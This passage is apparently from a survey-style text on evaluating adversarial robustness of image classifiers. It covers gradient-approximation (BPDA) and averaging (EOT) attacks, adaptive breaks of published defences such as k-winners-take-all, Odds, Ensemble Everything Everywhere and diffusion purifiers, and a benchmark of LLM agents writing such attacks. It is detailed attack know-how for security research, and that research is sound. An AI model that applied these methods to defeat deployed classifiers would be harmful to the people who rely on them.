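Some defences run a long optimisation on each input, so their derivatives exist but vanish or explode. To attack such a defence $g$, Athalye and colleagues write the input as $x = h(z)$, choosing a differentiable $h$ whose outputs $g$ leaves unchanged, so that $g(h(z)) = h(z)$. The attacker can then search over $z$ using the gradient of $f(h(z))$, which doesn't involve the long optimisation.

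BPDA is a poor choice when the true gradient is available. Carlini corrected the Sabre evaluation by removing such an approximation from a filter that didn't need one. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, found the same problem in the evaluation of DISCO, a defence that restores images with a neural network. DISCO kept 47.18% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under BPDA, but 0% when they computed its gradients directly.

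### Averaging over randomness

Expectation over transformation (EOT) is the name for the gradient averaging that broke several randomised defences in earlier sections. Researchers first developed it for inputs that undergo random transformations. With $n$ draws $r_1, \dots, r_n$ of the defence's randomness, the attacker computes

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f_r(x), y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_r\big[\nabla_x L(f_r(x), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(f_{r_i}(x), y).$$

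The attacker doesn't know which draw the defence will use, so the attack aims for an input that works on average.

Suppose a defence adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 2 to each weight of the linear classifier at every prediction. The gradient of the score in one prediction is then the noisy weights, which often have the wrong signs. Averaging the gradients from $n$ predictions with independent noise reduces the standard deviation of the noise to $2/\sqrt{n}$. The table assumes normally distributed noise. Its last column compares the average effect of one gradient sign step with that of a step using the signs of the noise-free weights.

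| Draws averaged | Noise in each entry | All three signs correct | Effect of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 35% | 53% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 57% | 80% |
| 16 | 0.50 | 82% | 94% |
| 64 | 0.25 | 98% | 99% |

Halving the noise takes four times as many draws. With 16 draws, most of the remaining errors come from the smallest weight, which still has the wrong sign 16% of the time. These errors matter least, so an attack can do well long before all the signs are right.

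Averaging removes only random errors, so it doesn't help against a deterministic defence such as the gradient confusion method of Javeri and colleagues.

### Thirteen defences that had passed adaptive tests

By 2020, nearly all new defences came with an adaptive evaluation, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues tested whether this had made the results reliable by attacking 13 defences from three leading conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS). They chose the defences to cover a range of ideas and reported on all of them whatever the outcome. Their attacks reduced the accuracy of all 13 well below the developers' figures, though not always to zero. The developers of 12 acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the other didn't reply.

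None of the attacks needed a new technique. The successful attacks were also simpler than those in the original papers, usually little more than gradient descent on a well-chosen loss. Many developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the $k$ largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input alters which outputs are kept, so the loss consists of many small plateaus with jumps between them, and the gradient on one plateau gives no information about the next. The developers reported accuracy under attack of 13.1% for an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Their black-box test was a transfer attack, and their gradient attacks ran for only 20 to 40 steps.

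Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps, but the loss fluctuated wildly and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They plotted the loss around a few images and saw that it jumped, so they measured its average slope over a wider area instead. At each step they estimated this slope from 20,000 random points around the current image. After 100 steps, the two networks had accuracies of 0% and 0.16%. This attack takes about two million evaluations of the network per image, roughly 200 times as many as AutoAttack uses on an image that survives its attacks. AutoAttack left Xiao's classifier, which uses the same defence, with 18.5% accuracy.

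As with thermometer encoding, adding the defence left the network far less robust than adversarial training alone would have.

**The Odds are Odd.** This is the Odds detector from the section on transfer, which assumes that noise disturbs adversarial examples more than ordinary images. For the predicted class $\hat y$ and every other class $i$, it computes how much of the predicted class's lead disappears when it adds random noise η to the input:

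$$D_i(x) = \big(z_{\hat y}(x) - z_i(x)\big) - \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[z_{\hat y}(x+\eta) - z_i(x+\eta)\big].$$

The defence rejects the input if $D_i$ exceeds a threshold for any class. The developers reported that it detected 71.4% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

Suppose the threshold is 4, and an ordinary image has a lead of 8 that falls to 6 under noise. The difference is 2, so the detector accepts the image. PGD pushes the lead as high as it can, perhaps to 25. If noise reduces this to 10, the difference is 15 and the detector rejects the input. A minimum-norm attack stops just past the decision boundary, with a lead of perhaps 0.1. Noise can easily reverse such a small lead, for example by reducing it to −6, and the detector rejects this input too. Averaging PGD's gradients over the noise makes the lead more stable but still leaves it abnormally large.

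The attacker therefore needs an error with the confidence of an ordinary image. Tramèr and colleagues picked an unaltered image $x_t$ from another class and used PGD to minimise

$$\|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2,$$

so that the altered image $x'$ would have the same logits as $x_t$. This always fooled the classifier. The detector caught 17% of the examples when it used one source of noise and 10% when it used ten. Averaging this new loss over the noise reduced detection to 0%, which is lower than the rate at which the detector rejects ordinary images. The developers had already tried EOT, but with the wrong loss. Tramèr and colleagues think that matching logits would probably not work if the detector protected an adversarially trained classifier, so that combination would need a different attack.

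### The "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defence

In 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence that seemed to avoid the usual drawbacks of robustness. It needed no adversarial training, kept about 90% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and did well against AutoAttack. The defence makes noisy copies of the image at several resolutions, classifies them together from several layers of one network, and combines the layers' logits with a rule named CrossMax. CrossMax subtracts each layer's highest logit from all of that layer's logits, then subtracts each class's highest remaining value across the layers from all of that class's values. Each class's final score is its third-highest result, so one or two layers can't determine the outcome alone.

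The developers also showed that attacks on a blank image produced recognisable features of the target class. This often happens with robust networks, so the result looked like evidence that the gradients were useful.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with the released code. They first ran the planted-example test by Zimmermann and colleagues, and the original attack found only 60% of the planted examples, below the required 95%. They plotted the loss and found sharp spikes, which mostly disappeared when they held the random draw constant. They then built an attack in stages. The table gives accuracy at a budget of 8/255.

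| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, crafted on a copy that averages the logits | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with averaged gradients | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more draws and a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Combined with an adapted Auto-PGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Replacing CrossMax with a plain average of the logits made the largest difference on CIFAR-10. The attack uses this average on both the forward and backward passes, whereas BPDA replaces a component only on the backward pass. It then transfers the resulting adversarial examples to the real defence. This works here because the two versions make similar mistakes, although the same idea failed against PixelDefend. In a test with Auto-PGD on 32 images, using more draws per step strengthened the attack up to about 100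 draws, but not consistently beyond that.

The table covers 100 test images per dataset, so the final figures could easily be off by six or seven points, but that is too little to explain the 51-point fall on CIFAR-10. The recognisable features were real, but they didn't indicate much robustness.

An earlier version of this evaluation overstated the attack's success. The attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured the perturbation budget from the previous stage's output instead of the original image, so the changes were up to ten times too large. Fort found the error, and Zhang and colleagues now save the altered images and check them with a separate program that contains none of the attack code.

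### Purification by diffusion models

Diffusion models generate images by gradually removing noise, and several defences use them to clean an input before an ordinary network classifies it. DiffPure, from 2022, first adds noise:

$$x_{\text{noisy}} = \sqrt{\alpha}\, x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\eta,$$

where η is random and a smaller α means more noise. This is meant to drown out the adversarial change. The diffusion model then removes the noise in dozens of steps, each of which adds a little fresh randomness.

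To attack DiffPure, an attacker has to compute a gradient through all its denoising steps and average it over the randomness. Storing every intermediate result takes too much memory, so the original DiffPure evaluation used the adjoint method, which reconstructs those results with a numerical solver during the backward pass. Small solver errors can make the gradient inaccurate. Lee and Kim instead computed gradients through a shorter process that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps. PGD with these gradients, averaged over 20 random draws per step, lowered DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 74.38% to 46.84%. For GDMP, a similar defence, accuracy fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06%.

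In the same study, DiffPure's accuracy under AutoAttack was 63.60%, almost 17 points higher than under PGD with averaged gradients. AutoAttack's variant for randomised classifiers doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) reports that DiffPure's developers had found cases where that variant was weaker than the standard version. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes AutoAttack's failure to vanishing or exploding gradients, memory limits and randomness, and adds losses at intermediate steps of the purification to help the search.

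Researchers then disagreed about which gradients to trust. *ADBM* (2024) objects that Lee and Kim's method doesn't compute the full gradient. It also criticises another evaluation for using too few iterations or too few random draws, although its gradients were exact. That evaluation used checkpointing, which saves the image after each step and recomputes the rest when needed.

*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) reports that all earlier checkpointing code also had faults. In some programs, rounding made the backward pass use slightly different time steps from the forward pass. Others used different random noise on the two passes or averaged too few draws. Earlier code also ignored the part of the gradient that passes through GDMP's guidance, which steers the purification towards the original input.

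They also criticised the way researchers counted successes. Suppose an altered image causes an error in 10% of its purifications. The classifier will pass a single test on that image 90% of the time. If at least one error in ten purifications counts as a success, the attack succeeds 65% of the time, but if most of the ten must be wrong, it almost never succeeds. The table shows how much the counting rule changes the results for DiffPure. The rows with approximate gradients come from Lee and Kim, and those with exact gradients from Kassis and colleagues.

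| Gradients | What counts as a break | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate (adjoint) | One purification, wrong | 74.38% |
| Approximate (fewer steps) | One purification, wrong | 46.84% |
| Exact | One purification, wrong | 48.05% |
| Exact | Any of 20 purifications of the final image | 30.86% |
| Exact | Any of 10 purifications at any step of the attack | 17.19% |
| Exact | Majority vote of 10 | 39.45% |

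The rows don't all use the same classifier, images or number of attack steps, so small differences mean little. Still, Lee and Kim's approximation seems to have worked about as well as the exact gradients when both evaluations counted one purification. Most of the further fall to 17.19% comes from giving the attacker more chances. The right way to count errors depends on the threat model. An attacker who can submit the same spam image repeatedly needs only one error, but has a much harder task if the service classifies by majority vote. On unaltered images, requiring all ten purifications to be right lowers accuracy by only two points compared with a majority vote, so ordinary random errors explain little of the accuracy lost under attack.

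Faulty gradients do make DiffPure look more robust when breaks are counted the same way. Counting an image as broken if any of ten purifications failed, *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) measured 36.91% robust accuracy for DiffPure under a full-gradient attack, while Kassis and colleagues measured 17.19% with correct gradients. Wang and colleagues also argue that EOT mixes conflicting gradients by averaging over all the randomness, so their attack concentrates on the purifications that are easiest to fool. Kassis and colleagues reply that this brings no benefit once the gradients are correct. In their own tests, though, the selective attack left DiffPure with 10.16%, compared with 17.19% for plain averaging, a difference of 18 images out of 256. They dismiss this as random variation, which seems too quick. But under a majority vote, the selective attack was no better on DiffPure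 and nearly nine points worse on GDMP, so an evaluator should run both attacks.

The most extreme case is MimicDiffusion, which generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. The guidance is a gradient, so the attacker needs second derivatives, which the software doesn't compute by default. The original evaluation therefore had no meaningful gradient and reported 92.67% robust accuracy. With correct gradients, Kassis and colleagues measured 25.78% under a majority vote of 128 purifications, and 2.73% when a single error counted as a successful attack.

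They also reduced DiffPure to at most 3.13% under a majority vote by using smooth changes that spread over neighbouring pixels and survive the added noise. This attack limits a measure of visible difference instead of an ℓp norm, so it doesn't refute a claim about ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255.

### Whether adaptive attacks can be automated

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have broken all 13 defences. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, a 2026 paper, describes a persistent cycle in which researchers publish defences and others break them with adaptive attacks. If each break takes days of expert work, evaluators will never catch up with new defences.

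An AI agent might speed up this work by reading a defence's code and writing an attack for it. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, *AutoAdvExBench*, to test this. They searched more than 600,000 papers for image defences with public code and got 51 implementations from 46 papers running. They added 24 defences from a self-study course that rewrites published ideas as short, clear programs. The agent receives the defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within the usual ℓ∞ budget. A defence counts as broken if its robust accuracy falls below half its clean accuracy.

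General coding agents broke none of these defences, so the researchers built an agent that works in four stages. It runs the classifier on an image, makes the computation differentiable, takes a single gradient step, and then runs a full iterative attack. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it completed these stages on 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 real implementations, respectively. Many failures were unrelated to robustness. For example, no model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. But when a defence did mask its gradients, the agent never managed to repair them.

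Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported higher results in the conference version that July.

| Attacker | Course exercises broken | Real implementations broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

These results contradict the claim by Tramèr and colleagues if it means that only people can adapt an attack. The agents write new code for each defence, so the results are compatible with the narrower claim that no fixed attack works on every defence. The benchmark's developers concede that attacks without gradients can break many of the defences, so some of the breaks may not have needed much adaptation.

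It is hard to judge the agents' skill from these percentages. During training, the models could have seen already published attacks on several of the defences, although giving an agent the relevant attack paper didn't help much. A perfect attacker might also score below 100%, because a defence that really keeps more than half its clean accuracy under attack can't count as broken. Coding agents have improved considerably since mid-2025, so current ones would probably break more defences.

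Running such an agent cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence in the original experiments. If the agent finds nothing, the evaluator still has to work through the defence by hand, because the agent may just have failed to get the code running.

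## What a measured robust accuracy establishes

For most classifiers, nobody knows how far the measured robust accuracy lies above the true value, even after a good adaptive attack. For some small networks, though, a verifier can determine whether each test image has an adversarial example within the allowed perturbations, so researchers can compare the attacks' results with the true robust accuracy.

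### How close attacks come where the truth can be computed

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, wrote the search for an adversarial example as a system of linear constraints in which some variables may only be 0 or 1. Linear layers fit into such a system as they are. A ReLU with output $y$ and an input $x$ between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$ takes one extra variable $a$:

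$$y \ge x, \quad y \ge 0, \quad y \le u\,a, \quad y \le x - l(1-a), \quad a \in \{0,1\}.$$

The constraints force $y$ to be 0 if $a = 0$ and to equal $x$ if $a = 1$, so they describe the ReLU exactly. The system also includes the perturbation budget and the requirement that some wrong class scores higher than the correct one. Any solution is an adversarial example. If the solver proves that no solution exists, the image is robust.

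A ReLU whose input can't change sign within the budget needs no extra variable, which avoids most of the computation. The largest network in the study has 107,496 ReLUs, but the researchers could rule out a sign change for all but about 1,900 of them per image, on average. The solver reached its 20-minute limit on only 0.31% of the images.

The table compares projected gradient descent (PGD) with the solver. The first four rows are separate networks of the same design, each trained for provable robustness at the budget shown. The last column gives the share of images for which PGD failed to find an adversarial example, among those that have one and that the network classifies correctly when unaltered.

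| Network and ℓ∞ budget | Robust accuracy under PGD | True robust accuracy | Vulnerable images missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional, 0.1 | 95.9% | 95.6% | 11% |
| MNIST, convolutional, 0.2 | 90.5% | 89.3% | 18% |
| MNIST, convolutional, 0.3 | 77.3% | 74.2% | 21% |
| MNIST, convolutional, 0.4 | 60.8% | 51.0% | 43% |
| MNIST, adversarially trained, 0.1 | 91.0% | 90.3% | 12% |
| CIFAR-10, residual, 8/255 | 23.5% | 22.4–22.7% | 18–23% |

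Most of these errors are small in percentage points, partly because few of the images were vulnerable. PGD missed at least a tenth of the vulnerable images on every network in the table, and more than two fifths at a budget of 0.4. A stronger suite of attacks would probably have missed fewer. AutoAttack came within 0.64 points of the true robust accuracy on the provably trained MNIST classifier in the section on suites.

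Tjeng and colleagues grouped MNIST images by their distance from the nearest adversarial example and ran PGD from one random start on each. PGD did very well when this distance was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the distance approached the budget. PGD succeeds only from starting points that lead to an adversarial example, and there are probably fewer of these when the only adversarial examples lie near the edge of the budget. Evaluators often report robust accuracy at the budget used in training, which is where PGD did worst on these networks.

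In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) tested how close an attack comes to finding the smallest change that causes a misclassification. They ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden units, using ten digit images and targeting each wrong class once per image. They then used Reluplex, the solver from the first section, to search for the smallest change that would produce each misclassification. Where the solver finished, the attack's ℓ∞ changes were on average about 12% larger than necessary. If every distance were 12% too large, the robust accuracy measured at 8/255 would be the true robust accuracy at about 7.1/255.

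In some cases, the smallest adversarial change was 30% or 40% smaller than the one the attack found. Taking random steps before the search didn't help much. A small step towards the true minimum led the attack straight to it, but an evaluator can't take that step without already knowing where the minimum is.

Comparisons between classifiers can be more accurate than the distances they are based on. The researchers also attacked an adversarially trained copy of the network, and the solver finished on both networks in 35 cases. Measured by the attack, adversarial training raised the average distance in these cases from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3. The true distances were 0.039 and 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The attack overestimated both distances by about the same proportion, so the errors nearly cancelled in the ratio. They wouldn't cancel if one of the networks masked its gradients. The solver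 finished only 38 of the 90 cases on the ordinary network, so the sample may leave out the hardest ones.

For larger networks, researchers can usually compute only a certified lower bound on robust accuracy. *ConvLarge* is a CIFAR-10 network retrained for *SDP-CROWN* (2025) to have a small Lipschitz constant. Its accuracy under PGD was 72.5% on 200 test images, and SDP-CROWN certified 63.5%. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) raised the certified figure to 70.5%, so at most two percentage points, or four of the 200 images, remain unresolved.

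An older verifier, α-CROWN, certified only 2.5% of the images on this network. The new method therefore reduced the gap between accuracy under PGD and certified accuracy from 70 points to two. The network and the PGD result did not change, so nearly all of the original gap came from weak verifiers. α-CROWN puts a box around the possible inputs to each layer. In $n$ dimensions, the corners of a box that encloses a ball are $\sqrt{n}$ times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, so the verifier has to rule out errors at many points that an attacker can't reach. Instead of using a box, the new method keeps the tilted shape that a linear layer makes out of the ball.

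This is encouraging, but the test was mild. The perturbation budget was an ℓ2 norm of 8/255, or 0.031, about a sixteenth of the customary 0.5. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over the image, changes each value by a seventh of one step on the 0–255 scale. Chiu and colleagues used a budget four times as large on another CIFAR-10 network, CNN-A-Adv, which was trained without a limit on its Lipschitz constant. Its accuracy under PGD was 63.5%, and the verifier certified 49% of images. Nobody knows how much of that gap is due to PGD missing adversarial examples that exist.

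### Why the small gaps may not carry over

The networks whose robust accuracy has been computed exactly are not a representative sample. Many were trained so that few of their ReLUs switch on or off within the perturbation budget, which makes them close to linear there. Gradient attacks work well on nearly linear functions, so these networks are probably easier both to attack accurately and to verify. Tjeng and colleagues tested two MNIST networks with identical architectures. The one trained for provable robustness had about 121 ReLUs that might switch per image, and verification took 3.5 seconds. The adversarially trained one had 546 and took 136 seconds, and the solver left three percentage points of robust accuracy unresolved.

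None of the networks in these comparisons used a purifier, a detector or randomised predictions either. Robust accuracies measured by attacking defences with such components have been wrong by tens of percentage points, as the last two sections described.

Researchers can also train a network to defeat standard attacks. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) did this in *SoundnessBench* to test verifiers. They gave small networks random inputs with random labels and chose a hidden adversarial example for half of the inputs. They then trained each network to misclassify the hidden examples by a tiny margin while resisting PGD everywhere else. AutoAttack and PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps both missed 206 of these examples in 26 networks. Measured robust accuracy on those 206 inputs would be 100%, although true robust accuracy is zero.

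In two networks that Zhou and colleagues examined, the hidden examples lay on average within 0.0003 and 0.0008 of a correctly classified point, although the budgets were 0.5 and 0.2. The regions of error may therefore be extremely small. The experiment shows that a failed search, however long, can't rule out such regions. It doesn't show that photographs have many of them, because ordinary classifiers aren't trained as these networks were, and the inputs had at most 75 values.

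Certificates also depend on correct software. Three established verifiers wrongly certified some of the 206 inputs as robust. Two of the verifiers shared a faulty assumption about average-pooling layers, which their developers have since fixed.

### Changes outside the budget

Even a perfect attack would establish a classifier's robust accuracy for only one norm and one budget. Scionis and colleagues found a classifier that did well under ℓ∞ attacks and badly under ℓ1 attacks. They point out that existing benchmarks don't cover sparse changes, which alter a few values by a large amount. Such weaknesses can therefore go unnoticed.

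Dai and colleagues (2023) built *MultiRobustBench* to test classifiers against a wider range of changes, including spatial distortions and colour shifts. Talluri (2026) summarises the results in *AUTO-ART*. Across 16 models and nine attacks at 20 strengths each, average robustness had improved, but the models did worse than random guessing under the worst attack.

That standard is harsh, because a model fails if just one of 180 combinations of attack and strength works, and a strong enough change can defeat any classifier. The result is a good reason not to assume that robustness to one kind of change will extend to another, though defences may still work against individual attacks. Developers can't test against attacks that nobody has thought of, but they can keep a few known kinds of change out of training and model selection, and test against those only at the end.

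### Tuning to the suite that does the scoring

AutoAttack is public and always runs the same attacks, so developers can optimise for it, deliberately or not. One way is to train many versions of a classifier and report the best result. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions, each of which would withstand AutoAttack on 60% of all images, and tests each on 1,000 images. If the results are independent, the best version will score almost 63% on average, by luck. The effect is smaller if all 20 are tested on the same images, because their errors are then correlated. The developer can avoid this bias by using one set of images to choose the version and another to measure the accuracy it reports.

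Training can also exploit an attack's weaknesses. Tjeng and colleagues noted that their finding about PGD suggests a way to train networks that only look robust, by pushing as many adversarial examples as possible towards the edge of the budget, where PGD tends to miss them. The kinks that Risse and colleagues saw in robustness curves at the training budget could be a mild, accidental form of this.

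Leaderboard classifiers show little sign of being heavily tuned to AutoAttack's particular settings, since the attack suites that Liu and colleagues built automatically barely lowered the top scores. However, those suites used the same family of attacks as AutoAttack, so they wouldn't reveal a classifier tuned to gradient attacks in general.

### Labels that stop being valid inside the budget

Evaluators assume the original label still fits the altered image, but Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) found in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that it sometimes doesn't, even when perturbations are limited to 8/255.

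Researchers trained a CIFAR-10 classifier that kept about 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, and used scaling laws to predict that robust accuracy would level off near 90% however much computation went into training. They then showed people images that had fooled their best classifier, and estimated from the answers that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because the attack had changed some images so that their original labels no longer fit.

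If an attack changes what a picture shows, the original label can become invalid, and scoring against it makes the classifier look less robust than it is. One classifier had a robust accuracy of 74%, while people were estimated to reach about 90%. If that estimate is right, the classifier was about 16 points short of what a person could do, instead of 26 points short of perfection. The human test was small, so 90% is only a rough ceiling. Invalid labels probably matter most for very robust classifiers, because an attack on a weak one rarely has to change what the picture shows. An evaluator can roughly estimate how often this happens by asking people to label a random sample of the successful attacks without seeing the original labels.

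### What real attackers do

The standard test assumes an attacker who receives a particular image and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that most papers on defences study abstract games with no connection to a specific security problem. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign, for example, can cover the sign or knock it over, and does not need to make the change hard to see.

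An attacker who is allowed to choose the image can try unaltered photographs until the classifier gets one wrong. Against this attacker, the CIFAR-10 classifiers in Bunzel's comparison that were defended at the usual ℓ∞ budget are weaker than the best undefended one, because their clean accuracy averaged 87.5% and its was 99.5%. The attacker would need about eight photographs on average to find an error in a defended classifier, and about 200 for the undefended one.

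Apruzzese and colleagues (2022) make a similar argument from industry experience in "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients". They report that people who attack deployed systems mostly use simple tactics, and that security teams have therefore not made defences against adversarial examples a priority. They want threat models to account for the money and effort an attack requires. But attackers use the easiest method that works, so this evidence doesn't show that they would avoid gradients if simple tactics stopped working.

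The usual reply is that small-norm tests set a minimum requirement under controlled conditions and were never meant to model how criminals attack classifiers. The tests define the allowed changes exactly, so different groups can repeat a test and compare results.

This is a good defence of the test as a research tool, but a classifier that passes has met only one of many requirements, and that one may not be important in some applications. A company choosing between two spam filters would learn more from how they handle the tricks spammers already use than from a five-point difference in robust accuracy at 8/255.

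### Judging a report line by line

Suppose a developer publishes this summary of a new defence for CIFAR-10: "Our classifier has a robust accuracy of 62% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. We ran AutoAttack on 1,000 test images. Transfer attacks had a success rate of only 5%. We did not run an adaptive attack."

The first line establishes that the classifier failed on at least 380 of the 1,000 images, provided that the altered images respect the budget. It doesn't show how many of those the classifier got wrong without an attack. If clean accuracy is 90%, the attacks caused errors on 280 of the 900 images the classifier had classified correctly, or 31%. If clean accuracy is 70%, they caused errors on only 80 of 700, or 11%, and the classifier is poor even without an attack. The line doesn't support claims about other norms or larger budgets.

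Using AutoAttack rules out the crudest errors, such as relying on a single attack with a bad step size. With 1,000 images, the sampling error is about three points either way. How much the attacks missed depends on the defence. For an ordinary adversarially trained network, 62% would be believable, since many such networks on the leaderboard have similar scores and further attacks have rarely lowered them much. For a defence with an unusual component, the same score could be almost meaningless. The "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defence, for example, scored 61.8% under AutoAttack but 10.9% under an attack adapted to that defence. The developer should also say whether AutoAttack printed any warnings.

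The transfer result adds almost nothing, because the report doesn't name the substitute, and examples crafted on undefended substitutes rarely fool adversarially trained classifiers anyway. It is also unclear what the 5% is a percentage of. If it refers to all the images, AutoAttack may already have broken every image that the transfer attack broke. If it refers to the 620 survivors, the transfer attack broke 31 more, and robust accuracy is at most 58.9%. That would be a warning sign, because AutoAttack missed those 31 images despite having full access to the model.

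The last line is the most important. Without an adaptive attack, a reader can't tell whether the defence makes adversarial examples rarer or just harder for AutoAttack to find. The developer could run several further tests:

| Further test | Likely effect on the 62% |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack on the other 9,000 test images | A few points at most, in either direction |
| Transfer attacks from robust substitutes | Little, unless AutoAttack has failed |
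| A second general-purpose suite | Usually a point or two at most, if the network is ordinary |
| Attacks under ℓ1 or ℓ2 | None, but they could rule out broader claims |
| A verifier | Adds a lower bound, but would probably time out on most images |
| An adaptive attack | Anywhere from no change to a fall to nearly zero |

The adaptive attack should come first because it could change the conclusion most. A good start is to attack the network without the defence's added components, then test the resulting adversarial examples on the full system. If robust accuracy stays close to 62% after a serious attempt, and the attack also finds planted adversarial examples, the developer has reasonable evidence of robustness to this kind of change. If robust accuracy falls to 10%, the other lines of the report no longer matter. Until someone tries an adaptive attack, the report supports only the claim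 that robust accuracy is at most 62%.
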